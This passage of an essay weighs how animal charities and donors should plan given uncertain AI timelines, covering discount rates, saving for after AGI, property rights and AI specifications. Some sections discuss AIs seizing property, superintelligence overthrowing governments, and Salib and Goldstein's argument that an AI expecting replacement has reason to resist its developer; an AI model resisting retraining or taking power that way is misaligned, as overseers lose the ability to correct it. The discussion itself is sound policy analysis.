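Dickens, who later argued that no plausible future combines transformative AI with factory farming, assigned probabilities to the outcomes on Bollard's list: 65% for no physical humans, 15% for entirely different food, 15% for no AGI, almost nothing for an AGI like the internet, and a low chance for the two outcomes in between. The other estimates leave about 5% for those two together. If we split it evenly, F is 85%, p is about 3%, and the pledge has a 17.5% chance of mattering in 2050.

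Dickens's answer is 17.5%, about 32 percentage points below the 50% that comes from treating the six outcomes as equally likely. Using the higher survival chance of 25% but keeping Dickens's timing would raise the answer to 36%. Using the later timing but keeping Dickens's survival chance would raise it to 35%. The two disagreements matter about equally here, and settling either one would leave a large gap.

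Dickens and St Jules also disagreed about how quickly eating habits can change. Dickens noted that nobody a thousand years ago could have imagined McDonald's, and expected at least as large a change within ten years of transformative AI. St Jules replied that over a thousand years, new generations with different values replace old ones, while after ten years most of the same people would still be alive and would still like what they grew up eating. I find St Jules more convincing about what people will want to eat. But even if those tastes keep hens on farms, companies might not keep their promises.

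The formula also values a working year after the transformation the same as one before it. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (2025) recommends Vaintrob and West's rule to people who doubt they can influence what happens after AGI. But it also raises concerns about a general shift towards quick results, because abolishing factory farming before AI transforms society could matter far more in the long run than reducing suffering in the next few years. A planner who agrees can multiply p by how much more a later year is worth. If p is 0.3 and later years are worth ten times as much, each later year counts as three present years, and almost any long-term project will look good. Vaintrob and West's demand for a specific reason is useful here, because without one the planner could make the multiplier as large as they like.

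### Which AI forecast goes into the formula?

Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on 25 November 2026 Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. Two days later, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, had a median date of 2040 for full automation.

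Both forecasts can be right because they concern different events. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, an account of an earlier interview, explains that minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg expected full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. Full automation could take years longer.

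A planner who confuses minimal AGI with the transformation can get absurd results. Suppose an advocate treats Legg's 65% chance of minimal AGI by the end of 2027 as the chance of the transformation by then and, like Vaintrob and West, sets p at zero. The McDonald's pledge would have a 65% chance of being worthless in about a year, which hardly anyone believes. Minimal AGI could exist in a data centre while restaurants buy the same eggs as before, so the pledge's chance of surviving minimal AGI might be 95%. Its relevance at the end of 2027 would then be 1 − 0.65 × 0.05, or about 97%.

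The planner can use any event as the dividing line, provided that p is the chance of surviving that same event. An early milestone gives a high F and a high p, and a later one lowers both. Estimating p is easier if the event is close to whatever would actually break the lever. For an agency that depends on a government, one candidate is the arrival of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow that government. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, sees a one in three chance that such AI could exist within a year if AI development doesn't slow down. This is a forecast of what AI could do, so the agency's p would have to include the chance that nobody uses the AI that way, or that the government keeps control of it.

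Some people do disagree about the same event. In the debate Patel hosted, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. If a lever has a 30% chance of surviving such an explosion, the chance that it will still be relevant at the end of 2028 is 86% using Erdil's estimate and at most 65% using Kokotajlo's, a difference due entirely to timing.

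Forecasts also change while projects are under way. A section of Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and a colleague was headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". That July, a commenter cited Erdil's median of 20 years until the full automation of remote work, and by November 2026 the median for full automation was about 13 years away. These forecasts are worded differently, so we can't tell how much of the change is a new opinion. But a planner who had used one of these numbers in a 20-year budget would already have reason to revise it.

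In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Skilled forecasters of world events and the general public were furthest off. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to 18. This is a reason to raise F a little if it rests on cautious forecasts. It is weaker evidence about when society will change, and it is not evidence about p.

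### A slow project and a fast one

To compare projects that last for different lengths of time, a planner has to add up a lever's relevance over many years. The simplest method assumes a constant hazard rate, h. The lever then has a chance of e^(−ht) of still working in year t, where e is about 2.718. If a project would bring one unit of benefit per year from year a to year b, its expected benefit in years is:

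(e^(−ha) − e^(−hb)) / h

Suppose a slow project, such as a change in the law, would help animals from year 5 to year 25. A fast project, such as paying for better equipment on farms, would help the same number of animals from year 1 to year 6. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the slow project is worth 12.9 years of help today and the fast one 4.5. At 10%, they are worth 5.2 and 3.6 years.

If the two projects cost the same, the slow one is worth more at both rates. If the slow project costs twice as much, the charity can fund only half of it for the price of one fast project. That half is worth 6.5 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 10%, so the slow project is the better buy at 3% and the fast one is better at 10%. The table adds three other ways to discount.

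| Assumption | Slow project | Half of the slow project | Fast project | Better buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 12.9 | 6.5 | 4.5 | Slow |
| 10% a year | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 | Fast |
| Nothing counts after year 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | Fast |
| 10% a year chance of transformation, and 30% of levers survive it | 9.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 | Slow |
| Transformation at the end of year 2 or not at all, with even odds | 10.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | Slow |

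The two projects are equally good value at a discount rate of about 6.6% a year, which corresponds to a median of ten and a half years. Vaintrob and West's nine-year median implies 7.7%, which makes the fast project slightly better. Erdil's 2040 date implies about 5% if no lever survives full automation, which makes the slow project better. Advocates could easily prefer different projects because their AI timelines differ by a few years.

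Vasco Grilo, a commenter on Vaintrob and West's review, thought a typical discount rate of 3% was fine. At that rate, the formula gives a lever that could otherwise last forever about 33 years of benefit (1/0.03). Grilo relied on Erdil's 20-year median for the automation of remote work, and agreed with Vaintrob and West's advice for anyone who shares their shorter timelines. With Erdil's median, Vaintrob and West's own rule would give a rate of about 3.5%, which is close to Grilo's 3%. The dispute is mostly about timing, although Grilo also didn't want to ignore benefits after automation. If Erdil's newer date refers to the same event, Grilo's method would now give about 5%.

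Vaintrob and West suggest another simple rule, which is to ignore any benefit that comes after ten years. Grilo showed that such a cutoff can matter even for a quick project. The Shrimp Welfare Project supplies equipment that stuns shrimp before slaughter, and Grilo estimated that a donation takes about 1.6 years to put a stunner to use and then brings ten years of benefit. A ten-year cutoff keeps 84% of that benefit, but a five-year cutoff keeps only 34%. According to *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, many corporate campaigns take three to five years to have any effect, so a five-year cutoff would exclude almost all of their benefit. A gradual discount seems better to me, since nobody expects every approach to stop working on the same date.

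The last two rows of the table show that a single rate can hide the chance that a lever survives the transformation. If the transformation has a 10% hazard rate but 30% of levers survive it permanently, the slow project is again the better choice. A survival chance of about 16% is enough to change the ranking. It therefore matters whether that chance is zero or just low, because a lever that will probably fail can still be worth funding.

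In the final row, the transformation is equally likely to come at the end of year two or not to come within 25 years. If it comes in year two, even the fast project loses most of its benefit, and if it doesn't, the slow project delivers its benefit in full. Short AI timelines therefore favour fast projects mainly when the transformation would come after the fast project has delivered most of its benefit and before the slow one has. A planner who thinks AI will either transform the world very soon or stall for decades has less reason to hurry than the median date suggests.

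A constant rate also doesn't account for how a lever's risk changes as it ages. One commenter on Šimčikas's estimate cited a study of more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900. Passing a referendum made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force decades later, and policies faced a much lower hazard rate in their later years. In the normal era, an old law might therefore deserve a lower rate than a new pledge. The same commenter doubted that this pattern would hold in such an uncertain future, and data from past state referendums can't show whether old laws would also be more likely to survive AGI.

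## Will property and contracts hold, and should donors save for later?

A donor who could pay for either of the charity's campaigns could instead invest the money and give it away after AGI. This option depends on property and contract law, because the donor would be buying a claim on a company, such as a share, and the claim will be worth something later only if people with power still recognise it. How much the donor gives to charity this year therefore depends directly on whether they expect these institutions to last.

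### The condition for saving

Saving does more good than giving now if:

R × q × v > 1

R is how many dollars the donor gets back per dollar invested if the claim holds, q is the chance that it holds, and v is how much good a dollar does at that later date compared with a dollar now.

Suppose a donor has $1 million for farmed animals and expects AI shares to grow tenfold by year six. Richer donors may have paid for the cheapest ways to help hens by then, so the donor guesses that a dollar will do a quarter as much good as it does today. If the donor's claim to the shares were certain to hold, saving would do 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 times as much good as giving now. The donor should therefore save only if the claim has more than a 1/2.5, or 40%, chance of holding.

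| Return | Break-even chance if a later dollar does as much good as one now | If it does a quarter as much | If it does a twentieth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | Saving never wins | Saving never wins |
| 10 times | 10% | 40% | Saving never wins |
| 100 times | 1% | 4% | 20% |

With a hundredfold return, even a donor who is very pessimistic about property should often save. But averages of R, q and v can mislead, because the three probably move together. The futures in which AI shares rise most are also those in which AI is most likely to upset the law. Suppose two futures are equally likely:

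| | AI moves slowly | AI moves fast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return (R) | 2 | 50 | 26 |
| Chance that the claim holds (q) | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Value of a later dollar (v) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| R × q × v | 1.52 | 0.25 | 0.885 |

A donor who multiplies the three averages gets 26 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 5.85 and saves everything. Averaging the results for the two futures instead gives 0.885, so the donor should give now.

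The condition applies to the next dollar, not to the whole fortune. A donor who gives away a billion dollars this year runs out of excellent projects and has to fund good ones instead, which makes saving the rest more attractive. Large donors will therefore usually want to give some of their money now and save some for later.

### Seizure, taxation, dilution and irrelevance

A donor can lose the benefit of savings in four ways. Only one of them, seizure, requires property law to fail, and it lowers q. For example, in 1918 the Bolsheviks repudiated the tsar's debts, and French savers who held Russian bonds lost nearly all their money.

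A tax lowers R by taking part of the money, and it is a sign that the legislature still works. If a donor's money grew tenfold, a 90% tax on the final value would leave them with the amount they started with. American foundations currently pay little tax on their investments, under a statute that Congress can change. In 2025 Congress raised the top tax rate on rich universities' investment income from 1.4% to 8%.

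Dilution means that the donor keeps every share but owns a smaller part of the whole. This can happen because a company issues new shares to pay for data centres, or because other people's fortunes grow faster. Dilution matters if the donor wants to outspend the farm lobby in an election, but much less if the donor wants to buy equipment to stun shrimp on farms, because the price of that equipment doesn't depend on who is richest.

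Money becomes irrelevant if it can no longer buy what the donor wants. If cultivated meat has already ended chicken farming, funding a cage-free campaign achieves nothing. If a small committee controls superintelligence, a donor may be able to buy a house but not to influence the committee. In both cases v falls to about zero even though the donor still has the money.

A legally sound claim can become almost worthless. For most of Germany's great inflation, which ended in 1923, courts let borrowers repay old mortgages in marks that bought almost nothing. This ruined the lenders, even though their contracts remained formally valid.

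### Will today's shares still count?

*On Owning Galaxies* focuses mainly on the risk of seizure. It argues that today's shareholdings are unlikely to carry over because property depends on power. It considers several kinds of superintelligence and expects shareholders to lose under each. A chief executive with an AI loyal only to him wouldn't resign just because the board had the legal right to remove him. An AI with its own goals would have even less reason to obey the board. An AI that cared about everyone would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge. Even an AI that respected the letter of the law could persuade people to sign their property away.

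Several AIs might protect one another's property, much as countries keep treaties, but *On Owning Galaxies* predicts that they would not extend this protection to humans.

The main gap in this argument is that an AI might follow its developer's specification, including an instruction to obey the law. Alexander's reply defends this possibility as one of several scenarios. Property might also survive because it is convenient. A group that controlled superintelligence would need some way to divide the gains, and a register of shareholders already exists. But members who owned few shares would have reason to propose a different rule.

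Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports that Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, sees a contradiction in assuming that AI does everything and that property law stays stable. "Contradiction" is too strong, since many people already live on investments without working. But these people, like pensioners, live among workers who still have the power to defend the system.

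How long the claim has to last also matters a lot. Somebody who hopes to own a galaxy needs property law to survive for a very long time, while the donor in the example needs it only until year six. Suppose property law has a 1% yearly hazard rate, AGI arrives in year three, and each year after that brings ten years' worth of change. By year six, the law has been through 33 years' worth of risk, and its chance of surviving is 0.99³³, or about 72%. By year thirteen, the total is 103 years' worth, and the chance is about 36%. If the break-even chance is 40%, the donor should save to give in year six, but not to give in year thirteen for the same return.

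The 1% is a guess. Property law is far older than any food agency, which is a reason to use a lower rate, but a particular shareholding can fail even if property law survives.

### What happens if property law holds

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate on AI timelines, ask who would own everything if property survived. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become more concentrated unless wars or taxes interrupt it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

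In the past, the accumulation of capital (machines, buildings and everything else productive except labour) partly corrected itself. A worker gets little use from extra hammers, so as the rich bought more of them, each hammer earned less and the workers who could use them earned more. If robots can also do the hammering, extra capital stays useful, and the share of income going to capital owners rises from its historical 20–40% towards 100%.

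That would be very bad for people who own little. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and in 2022, 42% owned no shares. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing, and ordinary houses don't help a factory produce robots.

Astral Codex Ten describes an argument that AI will give everybody equally good investment advice, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate and the distribution of wealth will stay roughly fixed. Trammell and Patel expect the wealth gap to keep widening, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies that small investors can't.

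Foundations that spend slowly would do especially well. American law requires them to pay out at least about 5% of their assets a year. If investments returned 50% a year, a foundation that spent only the minimum would still grow by more than 40%.

This looks like a strong case for saving, but Trammell and Patel also explain why governments might take much of the gain. They call for high, progressive taxes on capital because they see no other way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Such taxes would be hard to enforce. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade with returns of 5%, but after a year at most with returns of 100%. Countries would therefore have to agree on the tax.

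In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects to the timing of capital taxes. He argues that they hurt workers as long as labour still matters, and that economies would have to pass through that stage before reaching full automation.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if nobody needed human workers. Power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being useful. They suggest that societies could deliberately keep some power widely spread, just as office workers go to the gym because their jobs no longer keep them fit. They don't explain how to do this safely. If they are right, voters would probably use that power to tax large fortunes, including those that donors had set aside for charity.

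### Giving AIs a reason to respect property

If AIs did all the work, people would depend entirely on the law, whether they owned shares or received money from taxes on AI. In an essay on giving AIs a stake in the future, Patel argues that the law would survive only if AIs had reasons to keep it.

He compares people in that world with pensioners. He estimates that Americans with six-figure salaries give about a fifth of their income to the old. Few would volunteer, but paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or moving abroad. In the same way, AIs might put up with moderate taxes and human property because leaving the system would be worse for them. People start with some leverage, since they own the computers, factories and power contracts that early AIs will need.

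One commenter objected that groups that lose all economic power rarely keep political power, citing the European aristocracy. The leverage Patel describes would also shrink as AIs built their own factories, so an early bargain would have to hold long after people had stopped being useful.

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal version of such a bargain. They start from current law, under which an AI company owns its AI and can switch it off or retrain it. An AI that shares 40% of the company's goals is worth much less to the company than a replacement that shares 80%, so the company has good reason to replace it, and an AI that expects this has good reason to resist.

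They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. A side that attacks therefore gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. So both sides attack, and each ends up with 1.

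A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because the victim couldn't sue afterwards. But courts can enforce smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI supplies a cancer drug in return for computing power. If each side expects years of profitable trade, peace might be worth 10 units to it, and attacking for a one-off gain of 4 would be foolish. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. They think political rights for AIs are probably unnecessary.

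Trade doesn't remove the danger completely. In the example with trade, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since its payoff is 1 rather than 0. Each side needs some confidence that the other prefers peace.

Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people could keep selling their labor for longer than many expect, because of comparative advantage. Even if AIs were better at every job, their time might be so valuable that they would pay people to do less important jobs.

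In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property of their own would leave human property alone because each would fear being the next victim. This argument doesn't depend on AIs wanting human labour. Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where property outside federal land is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. He thinks they hold back mainly because seizing it all would destroy everyone's trust in property.

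In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says that after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories, Russian industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so confiscation can't account for the whole collapse.

The host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could distinguish between those who produce something and those who don't. Productive AIs could then rob humans without fearing that they would be robbed themselves. Assadi replied that today's productive AI will become obsolete when a better one arrives, and will then want a rule that protects owners who no longer work. This is a good answer if old AIs stay around and keep their savings, but it is weaker if AIs can upgrade themselves and never expect to become obsolete, which the two also discussed.

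Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly overtakes everybody else, or if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property rules. He also concedes that total expropriation has happened before, as when British settlers took everything from the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, whose society had been isolated for about 12,000 years. He expects AI to be different because many kinds of AI will join the human economy gradually, and he puts the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion at only 5–10%. During such an explosion, developers would have no time to build many more chips and would have to generate all their own data, which he thinks would slow research down. Forethought's note on world government described an intelligence explosion as fairly likely.

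That disagreement matters to the donor because hundredfold returns are most plausible in an intelligence explosion, which is also when AI property rights would do the least to protect human claims.

Such rights could also make the donor's shares less valuable. Investors in an AI company expect it to own its models and keep what they earn. If the models owned themselves, the company would receive only what they agreed to pay back. Assadi regards this as an advantage, because companies would have to train AIs that wanted to repay them. For the donor, such rights could make the claim more likely to hold but lower its return. Neither proposal would stop a legislature from taxing the shares or AIs with large fortunes from outbidding everyone else.

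### Should large donors wait?

In Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill argue that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion instead of before it. They think that philanthropists who take transformative AI seriously should expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times their money. They also argue that AGI isn't a deadline for spending.

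The argument for saving relies on a later dollar being very useful. Charities struggle to grow today because they can't hire enough good people, but AI workers could remove that limit. A donor could direct thousands of AI researchers to work on pandemic defences, or on neglected subjects such as population ethics. Forethought also expects a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. If a later dollar does as much good as one today and the return is tenfold, saving is worthwhile whenever the donor's claim to the money has more than a 10% chance of being honoured.

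The expected return is open to doubt. Davidson and MacAskill believe the market hasn't priced in what AI will do. A commenter on one reply to the episode said that anyone who could reliably earn such returns should start a rival to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm.

That reply is *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, by Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects. It reports that MacAskill's draft suggested a large donor give away perhaps 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%.

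Its main argument is that waiting can dilute a donor's share of philanthropic funding. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year, which would be half of all such funding, and future donors hold enough AI stock to give $100 billion a year once they can sell it. If the donor waits and everyone's shares rise tenfold, the donor will have $10 billion to give in a year when others give $1 trillion, so the donor's share will have fallen from 50% to about 1%.

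The tenfold return doesn't change that 1%, since $1 billion out of $100 billion is also 1%. The share falls only because new donors arrive. The argument also assumes that a donor's impact depends on their share of total funding, which would mean that doubling every donor's giving does no extra good. That is roughly true when two sides try to outspend each other in an election. But if every donor to shrimp welfare doubled their giving, the money could buy more shrimp stunners, which would do more good at least until every farm had one.

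Manifund's better argument is that money given later can't make up for lost time. New organisations need years to work out what to do and earn trust, and donors learn to give well by giving and then checking the results. MacAskill similarly worries that large-scale philanthropy may depend on real-world lessons that have to come one after another, however much AI thinking a donor can buy. He also said that the best gifts now may be those that let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. The two sides therefore agree on much of what to fund early, but differ more on how much there is to fund. MacAskill put today's good opportunities at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while Manifund pointed to the $20 billion it expected campaigns to spend on the 2026 American elections alone.

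The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks money will do far less good later in any case. A comment on the forum version of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes him as saying that by then people will either have lost, and perhaps died, or will be winning, with plenty of funding and few important decisions left. In *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines?*, a donor to global health reasons similarly. One reply there describes a future between those extremes, in which AI displaces almost all workers and people's wealth depends mostly on their earlier savings.

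Part of the disagreement comes from MacAskill's view of what is at stake. Another commenter on the forum version pointed out that he thinks some futures in which humanity survives are enormously better than others. On that view, a dollar saved to help choose among those futures could do more good than a dollar given today. A donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction, or to get hens out of cages before AGI, has much less reason to wait.

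Some large funders are already spending heavily. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given $1 billion to the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, the funder says much of the money it expects in future depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets", and its decision also reflected a belief that AI could transform global health.

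Forethought thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, probably because someone with $10,000 can give all of it to the best project available this year, while a billionaire soon has to fund worse ones.

Donors who wait also risk changing their minds about what the money is for. "Patient philanthropy", an older idea that Trammell originated, means investing for a long time, perhaps a century or more, before giving. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines a donor who instead gives $10 billion now to poor people, who invest it at 7% a year. After a century they would have about $8.7 trillion, the same as if the donor had invested it for them. The animal charity could likewise invest its $1 million today in the same AI shares. A donor who waits mainly keeps control over how the money is eventually spent.

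Forethought discusses guarding against a donor's change of heart by giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation bound by a constitution, but this adds another institution that has to survive. The purpose set out in the constitution could also become outdated. If it names caged hens, the foundation could still have a large fund in year thirteen when there are no caged hens left to help.

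## Which interventions remain worth choosing when future institutions are uncertain?

A donor who gives now has to choose a project without knowing which institutions will last. Being easy to describe doesn't make a future more likely, so a donor needs a better reason to plan for it. McKay first planned for the future that was easiest to think about, one with unchanged institutions. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord, Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world is 2038, but he can't rule out its arrival within nine months. He doesn't think this uncertainty justifies picking the most convenient date. He thinks governments should prepare for early arrival and also start on treaties and institutions that may take many years to build.

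It still makes sense to plan for one future when its probability multiplied by the planner's influence in it is high. For example, a former food regulator who could do ten times as much good if the food agency keeps its power should plan for that future even if its probability is only one in three.

### Three projects in three futures

Suppose the charity can afford one of three projects. It can campaign for regulatory approval of cultivated meat, persuade AI developers to include animals in their models' specifications, or build flexible capacity, which means money, trained staff, contacts and research skills that it can redirect when circumstances change. The numbers below are illustrative and show how much good each project does in each future, not how well animals fare there.

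| Project | Institutions persist | They persist in form only | They are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory campaign | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Shaping specifications | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Flexible capacity | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the three futures have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the campaign's expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 4.7. The next table repeats this calculation for the other projects and for slightly different probabilities. It also shows each project's largest regret, which is the most the charity could lose by choosing it instead of the best project for the future that occurs.

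| Choice | Expected value at 40%, 35%, 25% | Expected value at 30%, 40%, 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory campaign | 4.7 | 3.8 | 8 |
| Shaping specifications | 4.5 | 5.1 | 9 |
| Flexible capacity | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6 |
| Half campaign, half specifications | 4.6 | 4.45 | 4.5 |

With the first set of probabilities, the campaign comes out slightly ahead of specifications. If the chance that institutions persist is ten percentage points lower, specifications come out well ahead, and nobody can estimate that chance to within ten points.

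The second set of probabilities also shows how planning for one future can lead the charity to the wrong project. Multiplying each future's probability by the best payoff available in it gives 3.0 if institutions persist, and 2.4 both if they persist in form only and if they are replaced. If the charity planned for persistence because it has the highest result, it would choose the campaign, which is the worst of the three projects overall. Work on specifications is better because it pays off in both of the other futures. The charity should therefore compare projects across all the futures instead of picking a future first.

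A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would choose flexible capacity from the three single projects. This rule doesn't take probability into account, so the planner would make the same choice even if institutions had a 99% chance of persisting, when the campaign would be worth about 9.9.

Splitting the money between the campaign and specifications yields 5.5, 4 and 4 in the three futures, so it is never worse than flexible capacity. This result assumes that each project does half as much good with half the money, but an approval campaign with half its funding may not win approval.

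A constant payoff of 4 may also undervalue flexibility. If the charity could wait to see which future arrived and then get the full benefit of the best project, the expected value at the first set of probabilities would be 8.1. Flexible capacity would match the campaign if it captured 58% of that. This could be hard with slow projects, since an eight-year campaign that begins in year three doesn't produce a ruling until year eleven.

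### Testing a plan against many futures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed robust decision making as a way to plan for decades ahead without first agreeing on a forecast. Instead of trying to predict the long-term future, planners ask which actions today will serve our long-term interests. They use computers to test a near-term strategy against a vast range of plausible futures. A robust strategy does reasonably well across them, often because planners can adapt it along the way.

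Planners ordinarily start from a best estimate of the future and look for the strategy that suits it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) considers this method inadequate when the future is deeply uncertain. Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes the alternative as a stress test, in which the planner starts with a proposed strategy, finds the conditions in which it does badly, and can then revise and retest it.

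If the two futures in which the agency loses its power are equally likely, the approval campaign does worse than flexible capacity whenever institutions have less than a one in three chance of persisting. The planner could look for a version that does less badly in those two futures, perhaps by spending more on safety studies that foreign regulators or a successor agency would also accept. If that version were worth 8, 4 and 2 in the three futures, its expected value would be 5.1 at the first set of probabilities and 4.6 at the second, compared with 4.7 and 3.8 for the original. The charity would get less benefit in the best case and more in the others.

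*Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends policies with built-in ways to change. Its example is a climate policy with a safety valve that stops emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. The charity could decide in advance to end its campaign if supermarkets start selling unapproved food and go unpunished. Agreeing on such a rule is easier before staff have spent five years on the campaign.

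Robust decision making tests a plan only against the futures that someone thought to include. A planner who tries a thousand versions of today's food agency, some slow and some fast, may conclude that the campaign is robust without considering a world where the agency has no power. Whether a plan is sensible also depends on who adopts it. An animal movement with fifty charities can spread its risk across many projects while each charity specialises, so a project that would be reckless as the whole movement's strategy may be sensible for one charity.

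### Quick gains and regulatory reform

The first thing to check about any project is what it relies on and for how long.

| Kind of work | What has to keep working | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Quick gains under current rules | Today's farms, retailers and inspectors | A few years |
| Reforming regulators | The regulator's power, or a successor that keeps the reforms | Decades |
| Specifications and AI values | Developers' control of their models, and training that passes values on | Until developers build the systems that matter most |
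| Alignment research | Developers' willingness to use the results | Until superintelligence |
| Preventing lock-in | Access to whoever writes the lasting rules | A short period at an unknown date |
| Flexible capacity | The organisation, its money and its staff | Until a better project appears |
| Pausing AI | Governments that can restrain companies and one another | From now until the pause ends |

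Interventions that help quickly, such as equipment that stuns shrimp before slaughter, depend least on future institutions. A commenter on *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* would focus on large benefits within about ten years, because a society that AI had made rich might improve conditions for animals without the help of today's advocates.

Vaintrob and West, who advised discounting slow projects heavily, also suggest using AI in ordinary advocacy and raising money from people who have invested in AI. For example, AI could search farm footage and supply-chain records for evidence of broken animal welfare pledges. But the farming industry can use the same tools, and what advocates learn about today's models may be useless by 2030. Advocates should therefore choose tools whose benefits will quickly exceed their cost.

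Vaintrob and West are sceptical of campaigns against precision livestock farming, in which sensors and AI monitor animals. Lobbying for rules on it would take years, and by then AI might have changed farming again. Companies may also use the technology to argue that cage-free pledges are unnecessary because software already monitors the hens' welfare. That could make existing pledges harder to enforce even if every institution survives.

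Regulatory reform depends much more on institutions. *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* warns of an "institutional agility gap", in which governments respond to AI more slowly than companies do. In that case, advocates might at best keep governments from blocking progress, and corporate campaigns could achieve more. But if governments nationalise AI systems or license them strictly, influence over policy could become more valuable than ever. The same reform might therefore be nearly worthless in one country and extremely valuable in another.

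Policy work also depends on personal trust, which takes years to build and which AI can't easily speed up. The charity's contacts at the food agency will be of little use if the agency only approves what an AI recommends, unless those people move to wherever decisions are now made. Reforms that don't depend on one office are safer. For example, the charity could ask the legislature to make any successor agency honour existing safety findings, as well as seeking approval for a single product. This would help if the government reorganised the agency, though not after a revolution.

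Another option is to include animal welfare in AI regulation. Advocates have had some success with this in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A law is harder for a company to abandon than a voluntary promise, and one law can cover many companies. But it is hard to work out what the law should say, because AI safety laws mostly set out what companies must test, document and report, and it isn't obvious which requirement of that kind would make a model's behavior better for animals.

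### Putting animals into AI specifications

Work on specifications doesn't depend on the food agency, but five other things have to go right. A developer has to accept the change, its models have to follow it, and later, more powerful models have to inherit it. Those later models' values then have to affect what happens to animals, and the effect has to be good. If each step has a 70% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 17%.

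Getting a change accepted may be the easiest step, as long as it causes few problems for the developer. A sentence about the interests of all sentient beings is easy to add, but a model that refused to explain how to cook veal would annoy customers.

It is less certain that later models will inherit the traits of current ones. Developers might copy old specifications into new ones, and they use current models to produce training data for later models. The research group CaML has reported that training some open models on artificial documents made them show more compassion for animals in tests, and that the change survived further ordinary training. This is encouraging, but a company might train superintelligence by different methods. A long-term commitment from the developer would probably last longer than a sentence in one model's specification.

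The values of individual AI systems might not matter much either. A farmer who loves hens may still keep them in cages, because a kinder farm would lose money and close. Competition could put the same pressure on AI systems that run companies.

The work could backfire at the last step, making sure that the effect is good. A powerful AI with the goal of reducing the suffering of farmed animals might oppose ending farming, because without farms there would be no farmed animals to help. One commenter replied that a superintelligence capable of misunderstanding people this badly would probably kill everyone anyway. That is a fair point about extreme cases, but milder mistakes are possible. An AI whose values covered whales and dogs but not shrimp and insects could make life worse for most animals. Vaintrob and West therefore prefer broad values to specific instructions about hens. They think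 people who already have good access to developers should do this work, but they wouldn't move money to it from other promising projects without better evidence that its effects last.

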